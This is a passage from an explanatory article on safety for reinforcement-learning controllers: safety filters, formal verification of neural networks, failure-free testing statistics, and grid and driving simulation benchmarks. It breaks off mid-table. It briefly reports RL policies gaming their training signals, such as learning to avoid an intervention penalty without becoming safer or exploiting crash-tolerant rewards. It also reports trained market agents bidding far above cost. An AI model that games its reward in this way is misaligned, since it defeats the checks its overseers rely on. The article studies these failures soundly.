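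Checking whether an action is safe sometimes requires far fewer variables than choosing the action. A driving policy may process millions of pixels, while the braking filter needs only the speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. This helps if the gap can be estimated reliably from the pixels and if each hazard can be checked separately using a few variables. Hazards in a power grid often can't be separated like this, because disconnecting one line changes the flow on many others.

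A policy trained behind a filter may also come to rely on it. If the program records a good reward under "hold speed" whenever the filter brakes in time, its reward gives it no incentive to learn to brake. The penalty for interventions addresses this, and in the drone experiments it produced the lowest intervention rates. Krasowski and colleagues caution that on other tasks the program might learn to avoid the penalty without becoming safer. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* recommends using the same filter in training and in operation so that the policy never has to act without it, which works as long as the filter never fails. An operator could watch the intervention rate, since a sudden rise would suggest that conditions have changed or that the policy is operating near its limits.

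RL saves less modelling work when the filter needs a model, just as it does when training needs a simulator. A predictive filter already contains a model, the limits and an optimiser, the components of model predictive control, so an owner who has one may reasonably ask what the learned policy adds. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the safety model can be much cruder than a model built for performance, provided its error bounds cover the real system. For example, a car's filter needs a safe lower bound on braking, while fuel-efficient driving requires details of the engine, the tyres and the traffic. RL is therefore most useful where dangerous behaviour is simple to describe but good performance is not.

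## Proof and testing of a trained controller

A safety filter catches bad actions while the equipment runs, but engineers can also examine a policy before they install it. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, the Vanderbilt dissertation, recommends safer training, formal verification or both for policies trained in simulation. Once training stops, a neural-network policy is a fixed formula, so a computer can check its outputs for a whole region of inputs, and testers can run it for as long as their budget allows.

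### Checking every input in a region

Testing a network on a million inputs leaves the inputs between them unchecked, whereas a verifier can check every input in a region. It takes a fixed network, the region and a condition on the output, and returns either a proof that the condition holds throughout the region or an input that violates it. If the problem is too hard, the verifier runs out of time and returns neither.

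Suppose a tiny network controls the inverter on the street with solar panels. Its input s is the solar output as a fraction of the maximum, so it lies between 0 and 1. The network has two hidden nodes:

h₁ = max(0, s)

h₂ = max(0, s − 0.5)

reactive power absorbed = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, x), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, is very common in neural networks. The owner wants proof that the network's command never exceeds 0.6 units.

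The simplest method calculates the range of possible values one layer at a time, starting from the range of inputs. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so h₁ − h₂ lies between −0.5 and 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to settle the question, because the upper bound combines h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0, which no single value of s produces.

The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the problem at s = 0.5. Below that point, h₂ is zero, so the output is s, which is at most 0.5. Above it, both nodes are active and the output is s − (s − 0.5), which equals 0.5. The condition therefore holds. This calculation combines *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into cases, with *linear bound propagation*, which carries formulas in s through the network instead of plain numbers.

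In the worst case, each extra ReLU doubles the number of cases a verifier must check, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Verifiers are still useful because most real queries require checking only a tiny fraction of the cases.

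### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues applied their solver to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Its advice had been computed in advance and stored in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The developers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. These networks learned by imitation rather than by trial and error, but the same verification method applies to an RL policy.

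Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this testing insufficient because faults could lie between the tested points.

Reluplex checks the condition by searching for an input that breaks it. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. The solver stores the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a node into its active and inactive cases only if five repairs have failed to resolve it. Splitting about 10% of the nodes was often enough to resolve the rest.

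The researchers checked ten conditions. Two require that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for 42 networks in about 11 hours altogether. Proving a condition about distant, slower aircraft took four and a half days for 41 networks, and the solver timed out on the other four.

One condition failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and the condition did not account for this. After 11 hours, another search found an input for which the network's advice contradicted the table. This was a real fault, but simulations had already revealed it.

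### What verifiers can handle now

An annual competition measures progress since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each answered all 186 queries about the collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on these and some other queries.

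| Networks | Parameters | Condition proved | Violation found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| General image recognition | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network produced no failures, but its queries concern small changes to the pixels of particular images. The tool proved nothing about the traffic-sign networks, which are roughly 80 to 150 times smaller. The size of the input region and the type of network also matter a lot.

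The drone queries address a problem that the Lyapunov methods left open, which is that a learned function may meet its conditions at every sampled state but fail between samples. One other tool solved all 80 queries, and none of the rest solved more than nine. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network, so the proofs apply to that approximation and not directly to the drone.

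The power-flow networks are the closest match to grid control. They predict how much each generator should produce, and each query varies the load around one known operating point. The verifier checks whether the worst violation of a limit, such as line capacity or voltage, stays within a set tolerance. The designers had chosen queries for which a simple search found no violations, yet the verifier found six, which is a good argument for verification over casual testing. But these networks are predictors rather than RL policies, and a proof for loads near one operating point doesn't cover the other loads that occur during the year.

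Verifiers are software and have bugs. The competition organisers included queries with hidden violations or known answers, and recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for the tool in fourth place. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the installed network rounds every number. Katz and colleagues could not guarantee that Reluplex was free of rounding errors. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter condition than the equipment needs. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that other software can check, which would matter more to a regulator than faster verification.

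### From the network to the closed loop

To prove that following a network's advice keeps the aircraft apart, a verifier has to model the plant, the physical system under control, as well as the network. Closed-loop reachability tools start with a set of possible states and calculate a set that encloses every action the network could choose in them. They then use the plant's equations to enclose every state that could follow, and repeat this for each control step. If none of the sets of states includes an unsafe one, the system is safe for the period covered.

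The enclosing sets can grow even when the real system settles down. Suppose a controller corrects half of a temperature error at each step. An error of up to 1 degree in either direction shrinks to at most 0.5 degrees after one step and about 0.001 after ten. A crude tool tracks only the range of the error, −1 to 1, and the range of the correction, −0.5 to 0.5. Because it doesn't track that the correction is always half the error, it gives a bound of 1.5 degrees after one step and about 58 after ten. Better tools use formulas that preserve this connection, but their approximation errors still accumulate.

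This limits how far ahead the tools can prove anything. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on 12 simulated systems, including cars, pendulums and aircraft. No controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The longest proofs for a full set of starting states covered 20 seconds of operation or 50 control steps. The heating network controller of Lademann and colleagues acts every three minutes, so 50 steps would take two and a half hours, far less than the daily price cycle it is supposed to exploit.

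One tool covered 500 steps of balancing a pole on a cart, but only after shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of the original, which left under 3% of the original starting set. However, two tools verified a drone with 12 state variables, three times the practical limit for tables of the safe set. This was possible because they checked one fixed controller from one starting region for five seconds, instead of computing the best action for every state.

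Simulations suggest that an RL policy for docking a spacecraft obeys its speed limit, which tightens as the craft approaches, but none of the tools has yet been able to prove this for the full set of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit's nonlinear formula rather than to the network, which is modest in size, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

Progress has also slowed. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) described better results than the year before and speed-ups of up to tenfold. In 2026 the tools reached essentially the same verdicts on the same 12 problems as in 2025, although one tool became considerably faster. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that harder problems would encourage further development, but several existing ones are still unsolved.

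Training a policy to be easy to verify may help more than improving the verifier. In one navigation task, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. Researchers trained one policy with ordinary RL and another with a method that updates the network on whole sets of states. They then tried to verify both policies with four tools. The first tool took 412 seconds on the ordinary policy and 2.3 seconds on the set-trained policy. The second was six times faster on the set-trained policy, and the other two could verify only the set-trained policy.

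The result also depends on how the tool models the control loop. Three tools modeled a pendulum controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and proved that it met its condition. The fourth assumed continuous updates and found a violation. A small delay in a real controller could matter just as much, so an engineer has to check the timing as carefully as the equations.

### Replacing the network with a tree

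If a network is too hard to verify, engineers can extract a simpler policy from it and install that instead. A decision tree works well because it divides the inputs into regions and assigns a fixed action to each. For the solar street, a tree might absorb 0.5 units when s is above 0.5 and 0.25 units otherwise. These are its only two outputs, so it is easy to see that it never exceeds 0.6. The tree is less precise than the network, however. At s = 0.1, the network absorbs 0.1 units and the tree absorbs 0.25.

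The battery tree described earlier learned by copying the network's recorded actions. Such a copy makes small mistakes, which lead to states the network never visited, so the tree has no examples of what to do there. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) addresses this by running the tree itself and recording what the network would have done in the states it reaches. It also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. The resulting trees matched the original networks on a version of the video game Pong and on balancing a pole. Bastani and colleagues proved that the pole-balancing tree was stable and that a tree for a simpler game based on Pong never lost.

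These results are much better than the battery tree's loss of about 95% of the network's gain. The different training method may partly explain this, but Pong and pole balancing are also much easier than running a grid. The Pong tree received the positions of the ball and paddles as numbers, and a tree working from camera images would probably be enormous.

Whatever the method, a proof about the tree doesn't cover the network, so the owner has to install the tree and accept any loss of performance, unless a verifier can prove how far apart the two policies are. Ladner and colleagues include 60 such queries about a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The verifier must check, for each query, whether the network's output stays within a set margin of a simple linear formula in one region. Nine tools answered all 60, confirming the margin in 59 cases and refuting it in one.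 Engineers can then keep the network and analyse the linear formulas, with the margin added as a disturbance. However, the images in these queries come from another neural network, so the proof doesn't cover views that network cannot generate, such as snow on the taxiway.

### How long a failure-free test must last

Testing needs no equations, and a test on real equipment includes everything that a model leaves out. But it takes a long time to show by testing that a failure is very rare.

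Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system failing at that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of completing it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ

Safety standards for critical equipment set limits of around one dangerous failure in ten million hours. At that rate, the required test time T is 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years for a single unit. If one failure occurs during the test, T rises to about 47 million hours.

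Running 1,000 identical units in parallel shortens the test to 3.4 years. But if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit, the test would produce three dangerous failures on average. The units must also run under the same range of conditions as the finished product. A thousand controllers that all run through the same mild winter provide much less evidence than the same number of hours under varied conditions.

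Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation did this calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*, using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur at the human rate. Less serious crashes are much more common, so a fleet can measure their rate sooner, but a car that has fewer minor crashes does not necessarily have fewer fatal ones.

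By the same calculation, a PID controller would also need 3,400 years of testing. Engineers accept one without that testing because they can analyse its design and because similar controllers have run for decades. A new neural-network policy has no such record, and its opacity makes it harder to show that it is safe unless a verifier can supply the analysis.

### Making rare failures common

Most test miles are uneventful, so testers can save time with *importance sampling*, which means simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a driverless car crashes whenever a neighbouring driver swerves in a particular way, which happens once in a million trips. In ordinary simulated traffic, testers would need about 96 million trips to record 96 crashes. If they make the swerve happen once in 100 trips, they need about 9,600. Each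 crash counts as 0.0001 of a crash, because the swerve was 10,000 times more common than in real traffic. The estimated crash rate is 96 × 0.0001 / 9,600, or one in a million trips.

Dangerous manoeuvres are harder to identify in real traffic, because they depend on where everyone is and how the tested car reacts. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used RL to find them by training the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make an adversarial manoeuvre and which one to make. Ordinary RL works poorly here because few moments affect whether a crash happens, so the team removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic.

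If the same factor applied to RAND's figure, 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000. Even the upper end is feasible for a small fleet. But the correction depends on knowing how often real drivers make each manoeuvre. If the dangerous swerve is ten times more common than in the driving data, the estimated crash rate will be ten times too low, and more testing won't reveal the error. Hazards missing from the simulator, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, contribute nothing to the estimate.

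Power grids are a harder case than vehicles because there are fewer records of the events that lead to large blackouts than of ordinary driving. The method can still find weaknesses in a grid controller, because any failure in a realistic simulation is worth investigating, however unlikely. But estimating the failure rate requires event probabilities that grid operators may not have.

### When the policy changes

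Each verification query checks one network with fixed weights, so a proof does not cover a retrained policy. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the faulty collision-avoidance network, which would have required new proofs of every condition they had already established for it.

Verifying small networks now takes little time. Even if all 186 collision-avoidance queries took the full 116 seconds, they would take six hours in total. The time for a new network is hard to predict, though, because two policies that behave identically can differ greatly in how much work they take to verify. One set of queries in the competition uses networks that researchers rewrote to be harder to verify without changing their outputs.

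A policy that keeps learning in service may change too often to be proved safe again after each change. Some verifiers, including NNV from Vanderbilt University, can handle small changes in the weights as well as in the inputs. Such a proof would remain valid while learning kept the weights within the permitted range, but a wider range makes the bounds looser and the proof harder to obtain. Run-time filters avoid this problem because their guarantee doesn't depend on the policy's weights.

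Test results are also hard to carry over from one software version to the next. RAND's fleet of 100 cars would cover about 1.8 million miles a month, so a company that updated its software monthly would never collect 275 million miles on any one version. Engineers can reasonably argue that a minor correction leaves most behaviour unchanged, but that argument is weaker for a retrained neural network, because two training runs can produce quite different policies.

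Evidence can also become outdated when the policy stays the same but the physical system changes. If a row of new car chargers is installed on a street, a proof about the neural network alone still holds, provided the inputs remain in the region it covers. But the change undermines a closed-loop proof that used the old equations for the street, and any earlier tests were run on a different system. In a safety-critical plant, every change that requires a retrained policy would also require new verification and testing, which makes RL more expensive to run where a failure would do the most damage.

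## Simulation experiments on power grids

Almost all the evidence on how learned controllers perform on power grids comes from simulators. The best-known experiments concern transmission grids, which carry power between regions at 100,000 to 765,000 volts.

### How a grid fails

As van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), transmission operators must keep every line below its thermal limit, hold voltages in a safe range and match generation to demand. An overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground, so operators or automatic devices disconnect it to prevent permanent damage. Its power then shifts to the remaining lines and may overload those too.

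Suppose three identical power lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, together carry 240 megawatts into a city. Each line carries 80, which is within its limit. If a tree brings one line down, the other two carry 120 each. When one of those disconnects, the last line must carry all 240, and the city loses power. Engineers call this a cascading failure. To prevent it, operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single element. The rule caps the flow into this city at 200 megawatts, although the three lines could carry 300.

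Protective relays disconnect a short-circuited line in a fraction of a second, and generators respond within seconds when supply and demand become unbalanced. Operators take minutes to relieve an overloaded line, and they decide a day ahead which power stations will run. The best-known RL experiments use five-minute steps, so their agents do the work of operators rather than that of relays.

To relieve a line, an operator can pay power stations to change their output (redispatch) or change how the grid is connected. Switching connections costs almost nothing, but there are very many options. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has seven elements, and each can connect to either of two metal conductors called busbars, giving 128 arrangements. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that reduces these to 55 distinct actions. A grid with 36 substations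 has about 67,000 actions, and no existing method finds the best one on grids of realistic size. The rival explanation for slow adoption, that existing controllers leave little room for improvement, should therefore be weak here.

### The competitions

RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, launched the *Learning to Run a Power Network* competitions in 2019. A program controls a simulated grid and may change one substation and one line per step. A line that stays above its limit for too long disconnects automatically, and the run ends when any customer or generator loses its connection. The first edition used a grid of 14 substations and lasted a month. Later editions used grids of 36 and 118 substations and added planned maintenance, more wind and solar power, and an opponent that disconnects lines.

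The table summarises the winning designs that van der Sar and colleagues describe.

| Edition | What the winner learned | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, first joint winner | Which switching action to take | Nothing while running |
| 2019, second joint winner | A ranking of actions | Simulated the top actions; acted only above a warning level |
| Spring 2020 | Substation layouts | A rule for reconnecting lines |
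| Later in 2020 | A ranking of actions | Simulated the top actions; restored the standard layout when safe |
| 2021 | A ranking of actions | Rules, multi-step switching, emergency redispatch |
| 2022 | Guidance for a search through sequences of actions | Simulation; a separate optimiser for redispatch |
| 2023 | A choice among preselected actions | Brute-force preselection; an optimiser for redispatch |

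Van der Sar and colleagues identify the first 2019 winner as the only solution that relied purely on RL, without first simulating the effects of its actions. Some programs that used no learning finished close behind the winners. In 2021 the runner-up simulated 208 actions whenever the grid was in danger and took the one that left the lowest peak loading. In 2022 the second-placed team also used brute-force search, after trying RL and failing to improve on the search. The third-placed program chose among 1,000 randomly selected combinations of line switching and redispatch. Learning helped several teams win, but much of the performance came from checking actions in a simulator.

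A real control room would have to run that check on its own model of the grid, using imperfect measurements. Van der Sar and colleagues write that simulation with current models takes so much computation that operators often fall back on experience when a problem arises. The competition rules are also easier than real operation in one respect, since they don't require the grid to satisfy N-1, which covers the loss of any single element. The opponent in the competition encourages caution, but it attacks only some lines.

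The 2021 edition tested whether a program could predict when it would need help from a human operator. A program scored well if it raised an alarm shortly before a failure and named the correct area out of three. A limit on alarms discouraged programs from raising them constantly. No human operator took part, so the score measures how well a program predicts its own failures, which an operator would need to know before relying on it.

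### How much the learning contributes

The 2022 winner borrowed its design from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, took this design apart on the 14-substation grid. Their program does nothing until some line reaches 98% of its limit. It then simulates up to 250 continuations, and at each branch it tries the action with the highest score:

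score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average reward the action has earned, P is the network's prior preference for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries at that branch, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and P is 0.5 for two actions. One has an average reward of 0.8 after eight tries, and the other has 0.7 after one. Their scores are 0.97 and 1.45, so the search explores the less-tested action further.

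The table gives the average survival of each program, out of 8,064 steps (28 days).

| Program | Steps survived | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, a standard RL algorithm | 89 | 1.1% |
| Doing nothing | 847 | 10.5% |
| PPO, redispatch only | 1,670 | 20.7% |
| PPO, switching only | 3,250 | 40.3% |
| PPO, switching, trained in stages | 4,130 | 51.2% |
| PPO with expert rules and a tuned reward | 7,403 | 91.8% |
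| AlphaZero-style search, original reward | 7,486 | 92.8% |
| AlphaZero-style search, survival reward | 7,937 | 98.4% |

The untuned DQN program kept the grid running for much less time than a program that took no action. Expert rules and search account for most of the later improvement. The search survived 7,220 steps without learned guidance and 7,250 when guided by a learned policy and a hand-written heuristic. Zetto and colleagues conclude that pure RL is not sufficient, and suggest that the intelligence in grid control may come more from the search and the physics-based rules than from the learned policy. If that is right, a utility could get much of the benefit without installing an opaque neural network.

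The simplest reward, which gives 1 for every step the grid survives and 0 if it fails, produced the best result. Rewards that combined several aims did worse, probably because the search avoided minor overloads by rejecting manoeuvres that would have saved the grid. The program also learned fastest when its only input was the line loadings. It needed about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for PPO with expert rules.

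The survival rate of 98.4% is an average over steps, not the share of months without a blackout. The best program fell 127 steps short of a full month on average, with a standard deviation of 515 steps between scenarios. Those figures would fit a grid that survives 94 months in 100 and collapses about eight days before the end of the other six. Any other pattern with the same average and spread includes more collapses. The same calculation gives at least 19 collapses in 100 months for PPO with expert rules. A real grid would not fail this often, because the scenarios are harsh enough that the grid collapses within about three days if nothing is done. However, the scores are peaks reached during training, which tend to overstate a program's performance.

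### General-purpose algorithms and the operators' limits

Every competition team chose its own inputs and actions, so the results don't show how standard RL algorithms compare. Marchesini and colleagues built RL2Grid to compare them, working with staff of RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz. They tested algorithms alone and with two rules that imitate operators. The idle rule takes no action while every line is below 95% of its limit. The recovery rule uses those periods to return the grid to its original layout. Each run simulates a month, and the table shows the average share of the month that PPO kept the grid running with the easiest set of 50 switching actions.

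| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36, with line attacks | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118, no attacks | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118, with attacks and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

PPO with the idle rule nearly solved the small grid, but on the three larger grids no version lasted more than about nine days. Limited computing may partly explain this failure, because each training run stopped after 48 hours. The versions with rules still did better than those without, despite completing fewer training steps.

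The operators' experience also informed two safety limits. The first forbids unserved demand and "islands", parts of the grid that have lost their connection to the rest. Each step adds 1 to a total if demand goes unserved and another 1 if an island exists, and the total must stay at zero. The second counts the overloaded lines and the automatically disconnected lines at each step, and the month's total must stay below a threshold. Real operators have to avoid islands at every instant, but Marchesini and colleagues limited the total instead because common safe RL methods handle totals more easily.

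Marchesini and colleagues then trained PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, the adjustable penalty on violations described earlier, on the 14-substation grid. The trained program did poorly at keeping the grid running and still broke the limits. Its overloads were even worse than those of the unconstrained programs, which they tentatively attribute to the difficulty of optimising under constraints. Setting the limit to zero may also contribute. In the basic method, the multiplier falls only when violations are below the limit, and violations cannot be below zero. Every early violation therefore raises the multiplier permanently, until the penalty outweighs the reward for keeping the grid running.

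RL2Grid is still easier than running a real grid. Its data are synthetic, and real transmission grids may have thousands of buses (connection points). It simulates random failures rather than testing the failure of each element, as the N-1 criterion requires. Real operators also cannot connect every element to every busbar, and engineers disagree about how often operators can use the switches without wearing them out.

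### A shield under stress

A shield does not require a penalty for violations. The controller in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* can disconnect one line or do nothing. Its shield simulates one step ahead and replaces any action that would load a line above 98% of its limit with doing nothing. In the stress test, a line on the 14-substation grid failed at the start of each run, and runs ended after 200 steps, or just under 17 hours.

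| Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| RL with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level RL with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

In the two-level version, the learned policy chooses from a short list of broad switching goals, and a separate layer carries them out. Plain RL was brittle here, surviving 164 steps without the forced outage. The preprint also concludes that safety checks alone are too cautious, because random actions behind the shield lasted only 102 steps under normal conditions, which shows that a shield cannot fix a bad policy.

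The shielded RL program reached an average peak loading of 114%, although the preprint calls safety an invariant that the shield enforces whatever the policy does. Doing nothing can be unsafe after a line fails, and a one-step-ahead check cannot replace the recoverable safe set described earlier, which nobody computed for this grid.

The claim that the controller transfers to a larger grid without retraining has weaker support. All four versions tested on that grid survived the full 200 steps, including plain RL, whose peak loading was 88% compared with 87% for the two-level version with a safety filter. The test was too easy to distinguish them. The preprint has a single author, gives two different sizes for the large grid and still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures. Its stress results are worth repeating independently before anyone relies on them.

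### A utility's own model

ISO New England, which operates the transmission system of six US states, helped Shi, Zhang and colleagues test RL on the model it uses in operations, as described in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024). The model had about 21,000 buses and 19,000 breakers. Merging buses separated only by breakers reduced it to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches. The policy had to bring every voltage back within 5% of its rated value.

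Shi and colleagues trained the policy with 20 selected outages, each affecting one or two elements. They ran 5,000 tests with 10 new outages, chosen for variety and difficulty, and the policy corrected the voltages in a single round of control every time. In separate experiments on two smaller grids, they trained policies on models with deliberate errors of up to 20% in the lines' impedance (opposition to current), then tested the policies on the correct model. On the 200-bus grid, the policies still came close to the best possible score.

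These results are encouraging on a model far larger than the competition grids, and they count against the idea that a learned policy fails whenever its training model is slightly wrong. But they are weak evidence about N-1. If the 5,000 tests were independent, a perfect record would rule out failure rates above about 0.06% with 95% confidence, but only for the ten outages tested, under varying load and generation. Even if Shi and colleagues had drawn those ten at random, ten successes could not rule out, with the same confidence, that the policy fails on up to 26% of all outages. The model has about 3,400 possible single-branch outages, so 5,000 tests could have covered every one. It has about 5.8 million pairs of branches, so tests of double outages would have to use a selection.

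Simulated tests also cannot show how a policy handles conditions that the simulator leaves out. On the New England model, the policy was tested on the same equations it was trained on, without faulty sensors or delayed commands. Despite the paper's title, the policy never controlled the real grid, unlike a prototype in a control centre in Jiangsu, China. Shi and colleagues compare RL algorithms with each other but not with the voltage control already in use, so an operator cannot tell from the study whether switching to RL would be worthwhile.

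On the 200-bus grid, a policy rewarded only for good voltages moved all 17 adjustable transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 tests. Adding a reward for each transformer left unchanged reduced the number of adjustments.

### Voltage, frequency and emergency load shedding

Safe RL suits voltage control better than some other grid tasks because each bus has a clear voltage limit and there are several mild ways to meet it. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) defines two voltage-control tasks as constrained Markov decision processes. In one, a single policy reduces or delays six flexible loads on a 33-bus network. In the other, twelve policies each control a battery, a solar inverter or a flexible load, using only nearby voltages and a short summary of the rest.

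Operators have less time to correct frequency, which falls across the whole grid within seconds when a large power station fails, so they keep spare capacity, called reserve, ready to replace the lost power. When reserve and voltage support run out, the last resort is load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the grid running for the rest. RL2Grid counts unserved demand as a violation, but an emergency controller has to cause some of it on purpose. Vu and colleagues noted that load shedding based on preset thresholds usually disconnects too much demand. However, a learned policy that disconnects too little could black out the whole grid, so a limit on average harm is a poor safeguard for this task.

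Pan and colleagues also apply the Lagrangian method to scheduling power stations, where reserve is one of the limits. The policy controls 54 generators on a 118-bus grid for a day in half-hour steps, choosing which to run and at what output. It has one price for overloaded lines and another for missing reserve:

score = −operating cost − λ₁ × overloads − λ₂ × reserve shortfall

PPO limits the size of each policy update, so one lucky batch of simulated days cannot change the policy drastically. The program adjusts each penalty weight separately during training, as described earlier.

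Ordinary PPO ran the grid for £1.58 million a day, but its overload rate was 36% and its reserve shortfall rate was 7%. With the two prices, the shortfalls disappeared and the overload rate fell to 6%, at a cost of £3.50 million. Overloads were probably harder to eliminate because almost any generator can supply reserve, while only generation in the right place relieves a line. If the rate counts half-hour steps, 6% is nearly three overloads a day. When Pan and colleagues cut every line's limit to 85%, the overload rate rose to 16%.

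The safer policy also costs more than twice as much as the unsafe one. It is 19% cheaper than keeping every generator on, but 21% more expensive than a simple rule that starts the cheapest generators first and ignores line limits. The main comparison omits the method operators normally use to schedule power stations, which is an optimiser that accounts for line limits. RL's apparent saving in this experiment came largely from breaking the limits, which supports the view that safety requirements can cancel out the savings from RL.

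The software is fast enough that it could make testing much more thorough. It runs all calculations on a graphics processor and simulates about 135,000 half-hour steps per second for the 33-bus voltage task. At that speed, simulating 30 million hours takes under eight minutes. If no failures occurred in that time, the result would support a limit of one failure in ten million hours, but only for the simulated network. Pan and colleagues caution that good scores on their tasks do not guarantee safe operation of a real grid.

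### Several programs on one grid

The experiments so far put one organisation in charge of the grid, but neighbouring operators and power companies also affect each other. Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, studied these interactions with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. They found that wider use of AI could make a grid less efficient if enough participants use it, nothing restricts their choice of actions, and clearly inefficient decisions are possible.

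According to a summary by RAND, which published the working paper, the team ran thousands of simulations with a growing number of AI-equipped operators. Performance held steady until a critical mass of operators had AI, and then began to decline. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to respond to the unexpected ones.

The model therefore represents AI as an assumption about which actions an operator can take. Neither the paper's abstract nor the summary mentions a policy trained by RL, so the result doesn't measure how learned controllers behave together. RAND describes the paper as exploratory. It is best read as a warning that a controller tested alone may cause problems when it runs alongside others. Based on the three conditions, restricting the actions each program may take could help prevent those problems.

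Pan and colleagues trained five programs side by side in a simulated power market, each bidding for one company to maximise its own profit. If all five companies had offered power at cost, they would have earned £6,900 a day. The trained programs bid well above cost and earned £395,000 a day, about two-thirds of what the highest permitted bids would have earned. Testing one of these programs against companies that bid at cost would not show the price that results when all five bid together.

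## Simulation experiments on driving

In driving, as in the simulated power market, the right action depends on how others respond. If a car edges into a gap, the driver behind may brake or speed up, so a driving simulator needs a model of people as well as of the car. The easiest substitute is to replay recorded traffic. The robotaxi company Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

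Dangerous events are rare, and a policy learns almost nothing from more driving on straight, empty roads. The reward also has to weigh progress against risk, because a policy rewarded only for avoiding collisions can learn to keep the car still.

### Rewards that tolerate crashes

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 papers on RL for driving. A driving reward has to put journey time, comfort, fuel, traffic law and collisions on a single scale, although passengers, pedestrians and regulators would weigh them differently. Much of the value of a trip comes only at the end, so designers tend to add rewards and penalties along the way to guide learning, as at least 13 of the 19 papers did. One of these, a penalty for changing lanes, would also discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight teams that told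 Knox and colleagues about their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably.

One reward function for crossing an intersection is an example of poorly chosen reward values. It gives 1 for reaching the far side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, and the task ends after 20 seconds.

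| Trip | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
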